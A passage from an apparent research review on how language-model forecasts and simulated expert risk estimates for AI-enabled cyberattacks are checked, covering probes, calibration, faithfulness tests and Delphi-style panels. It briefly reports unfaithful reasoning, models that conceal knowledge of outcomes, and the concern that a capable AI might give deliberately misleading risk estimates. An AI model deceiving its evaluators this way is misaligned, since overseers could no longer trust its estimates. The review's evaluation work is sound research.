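A model's own answers shouldn't shift its later ones in a predictable direction either. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer the same multiple-choice question many times, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. In their main example, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift shrank when the prompt began with a few answers the model had given independently. It also shrank after the model was fine-tuned to match its early probabilities to its later ones.

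Reducing drift didn't always improve calibration. When Llama-3.1-8B started with five independent answers to common-sense questions, its accuracy rose from 50% to 78%, matching its accuracy when it answered only once. But its expected calibration error also rose, from 0.127 to 0.197. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale condition is necessary for rational updating, but that meeting it doesn't make a forecaster calibrated. Their questions had known answers and weren't forecasts, but the same logic applies to forecasts.

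### Scoring written explanations

Testing whether better explanations go with better forecasts requires a large set of forecasts with written explanations and known outcomes. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 55,463 human forecasts with written explanations from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015.

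The researchers described 60 features that a rationale might have, such as statistical reasoning, oversimplification or attention to the deadline. GPT-4o scored each feature as absent, partly present or clearly present. A regression then combined the scores into one measure of quality. The researchers measured the accuracy of a single forecast by how much better its Brier score was than that of the median of the 11 previous forecasts on the same question. They measured a forecaster's accuracy by average performance over a season, relative to others on the same questions.

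The table shows how quality correlated with accuracy. The "rated subset" contains rationales that other forecasters also rated for usefulness. The second study used different forecasters and questions.

| Rationales | Quality measured by | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tournament | GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Whole tournament | Older text-analysis software | 0.06 | 0.39 |
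| Rated subset | GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Rated subset | Human readers | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Second study | GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Second study | Human readers | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The second study is a useful check because GPT-4o could have memorized what happened between 2011 and 2015. The new questions resolved in 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended, and the correlations were only slightly lower.

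A correlation of 0.19 means that the quality of the rationale explains less than 4% of the variation in accuracy between single forecasts. One reason it is so low is luck. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, a good forecaster says 10% and the crowd says 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the good forecaster's squared error is 0.01 and the crowd's is 0.09, a gain of 0.08. If it does happen, the errors are 0.81 and 0.49, a loss of 0.32. The average gain is

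0.9 × 0.08 − 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.04

but its standard deviation on one question is 0.12, three times as large. Over 50 independent questions of this kind, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.017, less than half the gain. Even a perfect measure of reasoning would correlate only modestly with the result of one forecast, because it can't predict the luck.

Averaging also smooths out the occasional hurried note from a good forecaster, so a season of rationales gives a fair picture of how that person works. However, the higher figure may partly reflect effort, since people who take the tournament seriously probably write more carefully and also follow the news more closely. The number of forecasts someone made per question predicted accuracy about as well as the quality of their rationales did. The best predictor was accuracy in the previous season, with a correlation of 0.70.

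The quality scores were much better at identifying bad forecasts than at finding the best ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by quality score. The average Brier score improved by 0.09 from the worst to the best of the bottom three groups, but by only 0.02 across the top three. Extreme confidence and confirmation bias were among the clearest signs of a bad forecast.

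Human readers seemed to be impressed by long rationales. The square root of the word count correlated at 0.62 with their ratings in the tournament, but hardly at all with the accuracy of single forecasts. Comparing these readers with GPT-4o is somewhat unfair to them, though, because GPT-4o saw both the forecast and the rationale, while they saw only the rationale. They therefore couldn't judge whether the rationale fitted the forecast, which was one of the most useful features. In the second study, readers did slightly better than GPT-4o on single forecasts.

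The scores could be less useful for explanations written by language models, which the study didn't test. A person who hasn't thought about a question often writes a poor rationale, but a model can produce base rates, counterarguments and careful wording even on a question it knows little about. The correlation of 0.51 compares different forecasters, so it doesn't show which of a single model's forecasts to trust. The figure of 0.19 may also overstate how much the scores would help with that, because part of it comes from differences between forecasters.

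### Reading the model's internal state

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, looked for better information in a model's activations. They trained probes, small classifiers that take them as input, to predict whether the model's answer would turn out to be right. They mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained for forecasting. The questions had short answers, such as the court where a hearing would take place, so confidence here means the probability that the model's answer is right.

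The table compares the probes with each model's stated confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | Discrimination, stated | Discrimination, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
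| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right 70% of the time when it stated about 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated about 75%. The probe's estimates were much closer to the observed frequencies.

The probe's better calibration doesn't show that the model had a well-calibrated probability inside and failed to report it. The researchers trained the probe on known outcomes but didn't use those outcomes to correct the stated confidence. Since both separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, a simple correction curve fitted to the same outcomes might have closed much of the gap. On maths problems, where the researchers did apply such a correction to a model trained for calibration, its stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

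The results for GLM-4.5-Air are stronger evidence that activations contain information beyond the model's stated confidence. The probe ranked the answers better than stated confidence did, and relabelling stated confidence can't improve the ranking if it keeps the answers in the same order. The probe's advantage remained when the researchers excluded replies whose reasoning already contained a probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the difference that remained after a similar check could be due to chance.

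A probe can be used on a question before the outcome is known, but it must be trained on questions with known outcomes, so its calibration may not carry over to other questions. For Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the probe's calibration error rose to 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, though the error of the model's stated confidence was higher, at 0.178. Probes also require access to the model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

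### When the text leaves out what moved the forecast

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Sarfati and colleagues tested this by removing news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 460 cases, the removal moved Eternis-Forecaster 8B's stated confidence by more than five points. In 107 of these, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it normally did between runs of the same prompt.

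That figure is a rough estimate. The researchers compared the texts by their words and character sequences, so they could have missed a short but decisive change. Some of the shifts in confidence may also have been chance, since each average came from only three runs, and in those cases there was no real change for the text to explain. But in 78.5% of the 107 cases, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated confidence, which suggests that many of the shifts were real.

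The model's reasoning was far more likely to mention the influence of evidence that the researchers added. They inserted a misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet, into the prompts for 489 questions. On 81% of them, the article changed the forecast and the reasoning mentioned it. On only 2.5%, the article changed the forecast but the reasoning didn't mention it. The explanations here were therefore mostly faithful, but they described a bad process, in which the model treated almost any plausible article as strong evidence.

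A model's answer may also be mostly settled before it starts reasoning. The researchers tested a larger model from the same family, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, by inserting an empty reasoning section so that it had to answer immediately. On the main test set, the immediate answer matched the model's usual answer after full reasoning on 67% of questions, and its confidence was also similar (rank correlation 0.90). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points and corrected just 4% of wrong immediate answers. All the articles were already in the prompt, so these results may not apply to systems that search for news as they reason.

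An explanation can also hide knowledge of the outcome. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) describes tests in which models had to forecast past events while pretending not to know what happened. The explanations from models trained for long reasoning showed the fewest signs of later knowledge, so a reader would have trusted them most. Yet these models' results differed most from those of models that really didn't know the outcomes.

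A stricter test uses the explanation to predict the model's behavior. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, proposes changing the factors that were decisive according to the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Suppose a model forecasts that a ceasefire will hold and explains that this depends entirely on a planned summit. If the forecast stays the same when researchers add to the prompt that the summit has been cancelled, the explanation was wrong about what the forecast depended on. Researchers don't need to know the outcome to run this test, and unlike a probe, it works on any chatbot.

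The quality of an explanation helps readers judge a forecast only to the extent that it differs between good and poor forecasts. Suppose half of a model's forecasts are good, and it writes a balanced, well-sourced explanation for 90% of the good ones and 85% of the poor ones, and a sloppy explanation for the rest. A balanced, well-sourced explanation then raises the probability that a forecast is good from 50% to only 51%, and a sloppy one lowers it to 40%. If training has made the model write well regardless of how it arrived at its forecast, both effects shrink towards zero.

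Even an unfaithful explanation contains claims a reader can check, such as the date of an election or the source of a news report. A user who looked up the misleading article that Eternis-Forecaster 8B cited would have found that it didn't exist. That would have been a good reason to reject the forecast, but finding that every article was genuine would not have shown that the model gave each one the right weight.

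## How are model estimates checked when the quantity can never be observed?

A hospital assessing its risk from ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, needs the probability that a given kind of attack would succeed. No single attack can reveal that probability. Researchers can still repeat the question to a model, reword it and cross-check the estimates. To test accuracy, they have to measure calibration on another quantity that can be observed, or find a way to show that the estimate is wrong without observing an outcome.

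### Risk models and expert panels

A risk model divides a danger into parts that people can estimate separately. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them for cyberattacks carried out with the help of AI. Each has the form

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

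An attack has several steps, such as getting into the network and then running malicious code there, so the probability of success is itself a product. Each factor is the chance of completing one step after completing the previous one. If ten groups each made 200 attempts a year, with a 1% success rate and damage of $500,000 per success, the expected damage would be $10 million a year. (The numbers of groups and attempts are the baseline for one kind of ransomware attack, and the other figures are invented.) The researchers then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability. They defined ability by the hardest task the system could solve on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, or BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities.

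Nobody has data on attacks with AI systems that don't exist yet, so estimates have to come from judgment. Engineers face the same problem with nuclear accidents and use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting estimates from specialists. Its best-known form is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts first give estimates and reasons independently. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers.

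Collecting estimates from experts is slow and expensive. For the ransomware model, each expert had to give 50 estimates in each of two rounds, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. All nine risk models together need thousands of estimates.

Outcomes would do little to check estimates even for a dramatic, clearly defined event. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. It would take almost 200 years without such an epidemic to rule out a constant annual risk of 1.5% at the usual 5% significance level.

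Researchers have therefore begun to use language models as simulated experts. Each copy of a model gets a "persona", such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer, and answers in that role. Lorenz and Fritz automated the whole Delphi process, including the facilitator's role, in a method they call Scalable Delphi. With GPT-5.1, repeating the ransomware study took 11 minutes and cost $11.

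### Looking for failures

Lorenz and Fritz consider an estimator unreliable if it fails either of two tests, but they don't claim that passing both shows an estimate is right. The estimator must be calibrated on similar quantities that can be measured, and its estimates must move in the right direction when someone adds or removes relevant evidence. They count agreement with human experts and sound written reasoning only as supporting evidence, because experts can be wrong and a wrong estimate can come with good arguments.

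To test calibration, the researchers used the published scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one score at a time and asked a panel of five personas to estimate it from the remaining scores and descriptions of the agents. To test evidence sensitivity, they repeated this without the names of the agents or the benchmark. The table shows the main results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, with errors in percentage points.

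| Benchmark | Correlation, names withheld | Correlation, full information | Average error, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.30 | 0.71 | 5.7 and 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | −0.22 | 0.97 | 4.5 and 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | −0.40 | 0.92 | 5.6 and 4.9 | 16.7 |

The BountyBench correlations compare agents within one type of task, such as finding or repairing a vulnerability. Across all its task types, the correlation with full information was 0.95 to 0.97, partly because some types are much easier than others. Overall correlations for the two models on the three benchmarks ranged from 0.91 to 0.98.

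The design of the test can produce these negative correlations. Suppose three agents score 10%, 20% and 60%, and each is hidden in turn. Someone who knows nothing about the hidden agent might guess the average of the other two, which is 40% for the worst agent, 35% for the middle one and 15% for the best. Better agents get lower guesses, so the correlation is −1. A panel that stays close to the average will therefore score below zero, and the rise from −0.40 to 0.92 somewhat exaggerates how much the panel learned from the extra information.

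Even so, the panels clearly used the information they were given. Most of the improvement came from the names of the agents, while a description of the benchmark alone barely helped. When given the names, one persona estimated about 30% for GPT-4o because it expected the model to do better than o3-mini (22.5%) and worse than Claude Opus (38%). Without the names, it looked for a pattern in the numbers.

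Memorized scores probably explain little of the result, although an early version of Cybench came out before the models' training data ended. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for the Cybench scores without providing other results for comparison, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points on average and Claude Opus 4.1 by 13.4, about four and three times their errors in the main test. When the researchers counted only agents whose results appeared after each model's training data ended, the errors were only slightly higher than in the main test, at 5.3 and 6.7 points.

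The panels were much worse at estimating their own uncertainty. Each persona gave a range of plausible values along with its estimate, and these ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The prompts set no confidence level, so there is no exact target for these rates, but ranges of plausible values should contain the true score more often than not, and on the worst benchmark they did not.

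This matters because risk models use the ranges as well as the best guesses. Murray, Quarks and colleagues turned each range into a probability distribution. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the mean of that distribution is

mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

A baseline with a most likely value of 10 and a range from 5 to 75 has a mean of 20. If a simulated expert gives the same most likely value but a range from 8 to 12, the mean falls to 10 and the estimated damage halves. Something like this happened in two of the nine models, on espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, where AI appeared to reduce the total risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to ranges that were too narrow and symmetrical, and partly to the simulated experts' view that current AI tools would sometimes hinder an attacker.

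### From benchmark scores to real attacks

The calibration results support estimates of real attacks only if a panel that can predict benchmark scores can also predict whether criminals will succeed. On Cybench, the panel saw the scores of 19 other agents on the same exercises, so it mostly had to decide where the hidden agent belonged among them. But someone estimating the success of a future attack has no list of similar attacks with known success rates.

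Risk models also require estimates about AI systems more capable than any that exist. In the closest equivalent in the test, the hidden agent was better than every agent the panels had seen, so they had to extrapolate beyond the known scores. Their calibration error on CyberGym was largest in this case.

The benchmark also tested a simpler version of the method, with a single round of answers and without the summary and revision that define a Delphi study. This may not matter much, since Murray and colleagues found that a second round didn't significantly change the quality of their simulated estimates. But a second round can make an estimate worse, as the ransom question below shows.

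In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection, based partly on a workshop with 22 experts. Benchmarks measure performance under controlled conditions, whereas a real attack involves people who adapt, defenders who respond and targets that differ widely. They consider benchmark results most useful as signs that an ability exists, and poor measures of how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Three of the paper's authors also worked on the cyber-risk models.

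The benchmark test is much better at ruling out an estimator than at approving one. If a panel couldn't place a hidden agent among 19 known ones, there would be little reason to trust it on harder questions. Among the open models that Lorenz and Fritz tested, Llama 4 Maverick came closest to failing, with a correlation of 0.74 on Cybench and an average error of 10.8 points. Passing shows that a panel can use information about AI systems, but it provides almost no evidence of the other skills the panel needs, such as judging how many criminals would take up a new tool.

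### When a more capable AI lowers the estimate

Researchers can test evidence sensitivity directly on the unobservable quantity. Suppose a simulated expert puts an attacker's chance of success at 45% with an AI that can solve every task up to task 3, and at 40% with one that can solve every task up to task 4. The second AI can do everything the first can, and an attacker can always leave the extra ability unused. If nothing else changes, the chance of success can't be lower with the second AI. At least one estimate must therefore be wrong by 2.5 points or more, even though the true values are unknown.

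This is a monotonicity test, which checks that one quantity never falls when another rises. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts in the ransomware model sometimes failed it by giving lower estimates for harder tasks. The total risk calculated from their estimates didn't rise steadily with AI ability, whereas the total from the human estimates did.

The researchers suggest that a simulated expert may respond to how relevant a task seems to the attack instead of to the overall ability it implies. They may also have ranked the tasks in the wrong order. A wrong order could explain the model's mistake but wouldn't make both numbers right, because the instructions said that the AI could also solve every task ranked below the one described. Chance may account for some of the smaller breaches. If a single estimate varied by 4 points between runs, as in Kauk's study of extinction,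 two averages over five personas would typically differ by about 2 points by chance, though a gap of 5 points would be rare.

The human experts had an advantage because they saw all the tasks at once and could make their numbers rise from one to the next. A model that answered all the levels in one conversation could do the same, just as models gave more coherent probabilities when they answered related questions together. Even so, one expert gave the same estimate for every task, which passes the test but suggests that the expert ignored AI ability, and another gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI.

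The test also depends on holding everything else fixed. If defenders get the better AI too, attacks may become less successful, and a lower estimate would be reasonable. It is also less clear whether the estimate should be higher with a weak AI than with no AI, because the weak AI may mislead attackers who rely on it.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports related checks on simulated experts. Their estimates changed coherently when the researchers varied the attacker's skill or the strength of the defences. The researchers also described the same AI systems by their scores on two different benchmarks, which should not have changed the estimated effect on risk. The two estimates were always within 3.6 percentage points of each other.

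These tests check whether an estimate moves in the right direction, but they are little help in judging how far it should move. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study in which 22 experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. They then gave GPT-5.1 measurements made after 2018, which showed the ice sheets contributing almost exactly what the trend from 2000 to 2010 implied. The median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. The estimate for 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. A small reduction seems reasonable, because faster melting would have been a reason to raise the estimate. But the measurements covered only three to six years. The test does not show whether they justify cutting the estimate for 2300 by 237 millimetres, and Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that they do.

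An estimator can also be too sensitive. Eternis-Forecaster 8B, for example, changed its forecasts on most questions when given a made-up article. A test that adds only genuine information wouldn't reveal this problem.

### What agreement with experts is worth

One set of human estimates comes from Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that someone with AI help could develop working malware, given a 25% chance without it. Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to their simulated panels. Murray and colleagues' study came out after the training data of both models ended, so the models couldn't have copied the experts' answers.

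Lorenz and Fritz note that GPT-5.1 was closer to human panel A (5.0 points away on average) than human panel B was (16.6 points). GPT-5.1 was therefore at least 11.6 points from panel B on average, so anyone who had recruited only that panel would have seen a much larger disagreement. We don't know which panel was closer to the truth, but their average errors must add up to at least 16.6 points, so at least one panel was wrong by an average of 8.3 points or more. Agreement with either panel therefore can't establish that an estimate's average error is below 8.3 points.

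On a task called "Unbreakable", the models differed from both human panels. The simulated panels estimated a 51% to 61% chance of success, while the people estimated 30% to 39%. The researchers had ranked the tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them, but the human experts pointed out that this one took a long time without being technically difficult. The models may have mistaken the long solving time for a sign of difficulty. Testing whether models and people agree can reveal this kind of mistake.

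The ransomware study compares model and human estimates on more quantities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their simulated expert and report that its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. They don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative differences, but the 6% is probably relative, because the same passage gives a gap of up to 70% for other quantities, which can only be relative.

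The difference between a 6% error and a six-point error matters when a risk model multiplies the probabilities of several steps. Suppose an attack has five steps, and experts give each a 50% chance. If a model's estimates are all 6% lower in relative terms, at 47%, its probability for the whole attack is 27% lower than the experts'. If they are all six percentage points lower, at 44%, the probability for the whole attack is 47% lower. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out, but one model's errors may well all be in the same direction.

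For quantities other than probabilities, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave lower values than the experts did. Lorenz and Fritz compared their own panels with the same nine experts (Fritz is also a co-author of the ransomware study) and found that the direction of the gap depended on the model. These are the median estimates for the most capable AI in the study:

| | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
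|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts (product) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The Claude Opus 4.1 panel's estimates imply about 19 times as many attempts as the GPT-5.1 panel's. Both panels gave similar reasons, including limits set by law enforcement and a crowded criminal market, so a reader of the explanations couldn't have predicted the gap. Lorenz and Fritz labelled 11 patterns of reasoning in 1,862 human and simulated explanations. After accounting for the panel and the question, these patterns explained only about another 2% of the variation in the estimates.

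The models agreed best with people when the AI was weak or the date was near. This agreement is limited evidence of the models' skill, because both groups received the same baseline. An estimator that repeated the baseline would also be close to the experts when they expected little change. On distant or open-ended questions, where the baseline is less useful, the simulated panels differed from people and from each other. For the sea level in 2300, the medians of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 differed by a factor of 2.6.

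### A repair or a fit to the expected answer?

One disagreement with the human experts depended on the wording of the question. The ransomware study asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. The accompanying sheet listed an average payment of $550,000 and a 30% share of victims who pay. The human experts started from $550,000. In each simulated panel, four of the five personas multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, which is the average if victims who don't pay are counted as zero.

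Lorenz and Fritz found this by reading the models' reasoning. They then reworded the question to ask explicitly for the average among victims who pay. These are the median answers in the first round, in thousands of dollars:

| | Weakest AI | Most capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 550 | 750 |
| GPT-5.1, original wording | 180 | 220 |
| GPT-5.1, new wording | 575 | 700 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, original wording | 175 | 575 |
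| Claude Opus 4.1, new wording | 575 | 1,000 |

The sheet supports both readings and every GPT-5.1 persona noticed the inconsistency, which is good evidence that the ambiguity was real. If the starting figure was the only problem, the new wording should have multiplied every estimate by about 3.3 (550 divided by 165). It multiplied both of GPT-5.1's medians by 3.2. For Claude Opus 4.1, it multiplied the estimate for the weakest AI by 3.3 but the one for the most capable AI by only 1.7, so the rewording must have affected that model's answers in some way beyond replacing the starting figure.

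The risk model determines whether the new question was the right one, regardless of how the human experts answered. If another step in the calculation multiplies the ransom by the share of victims who pay, the model needs the $550,000 figure, and the rewording corrected the question. If no step does, the model needs the $165,000 figure, and the human experts overstated the ransom more than threefold. Lorenz and Fritz treat the higher figure as the intended one, but a literal reader of the original question could reasonably have chosen the lower one.

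The researchers also looked for a fault because the models disagreed with people. If an ambiguity had misled both groups in the same way, they would have agreed and nobody would have investigated. It would be fairer to check the wording of all ten questions against the formula before comparing any answers. Without that check, rewording questions until the models match the experts will increase agreement whether or not the estimates improve. The weakest AI's near-perfect match is also weak evidence of good judgment, since $575,000 is only slightly above a number printed on the sheet.

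The second round of the Delphi process made this error worse. One Claude Opus 4.1 persona had started from the intended figure and answered $575,000. After reading in a summary that the average was $254,000 and that one estimate was notably higher, it lowered its answer to $275,000 because its first answer was an outlier. The equivalent GPT-5.1 persona kept its estimate, suspecting that the others had misread the question. Claude Opus 4.1's written explanations mentioned neither starting figure, so only someone with access to its fuller reasoning could have found the cause of the error.

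### Panels that agree too easily

Human panels disagree partly because their members have had different careers and know different things, whereas personas simulated by one model have different job descriptions but the same training. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that two personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona on two models differed by 4.8. After the second round, the gap between personas had shrunk to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. A user who saw only one model's final answers would think the panel had almost reached a consensus. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between models as signs of uncertainty.

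Murray, Quarks and colleagues also found less variation among simulated experts than among people. This would be an improvement if the people disagreed only because some were careless, but a loss if they disagreed because the evidence supports a wide range of answers.

Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, found similar uniformity in surveys of people who monitor organisations for cyberattacks. The researchers gave six models the professional details of six real respondents and ran each model ten times. The simulated answers rarely matched the real respondents' answers and tended towards moderate, generic views. They also asked the models to reproduce the overall results of annual industry surveys from 2017 to 2025. Each model gave much the same results on every run, but none followed the changes from year to year. The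 researchers conclude that simulated respondents are useful for trying out a questionnaire but can't replace experts.

This evidence against simulated risk estimates is weaker than it first appears. Many of the questions concerned the respondents' own workplaces, such as how far their team had adopted AI, and no outsider could know that from a job title and a sector. The models were also fairly old, and two of them were small. The finding that applies best to risk estimates is that the models' answers were stable but agreed poorly with people's.

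Jackson and colleagues raise another problem, specific to risks from AI, which they call epistemic circularity. The systems estimating the danger are the same kind of system as those being assessed. They may share a blind spot about what such systems can do, and a sufficiently capable system might give misleading estimates on purpose. Comparing several language models wouldn't remove a fault they all share. Human experts provide an outside check, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the experts' estimates are uncertain too.

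People can also check individual estimates without producing a full set of their own. To test one of their expert reviewers, Murray, Barrett and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since a reviewer who catches only 40% of such errors would still catch all three about 6% of the time. The test also covered only those particular errors, all in estimates for attacks without AI, where experts can draw on past cases.

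Another possible check compares the product of all the steps with a direct estimate of the total. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post about the cyber-risk models, suspects that asking experts directly about the overall annual risk would give better answers than asking about each technique at each level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues accept that dividing a question too finely can leave out routes to success that an expert would have considered in an overall judgment. If the two methods give very different totals, at least one must be wrong, but the comparison can't show which.

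How accurate a risk model needs to be depends on its use. Suppose one defence would cut the success rate of attacks from 2% to 1%, and another that costs the same would cut it to 1.5%. The first is better whether there are 8,370 attempts a year or 157,500, so the 19-fold gap between the estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 wouldn't affect the choice. But suppose a regulator prohibited any AI system that would raise expected annual damage above $1 billion. If 2% of attacks succeeded and each success cost $500,000, the expected damage would be about $84 million using the lower estimate and $1.6 billion using the higher one, so the regulator's decision would depend on which language model supplied the estimate.
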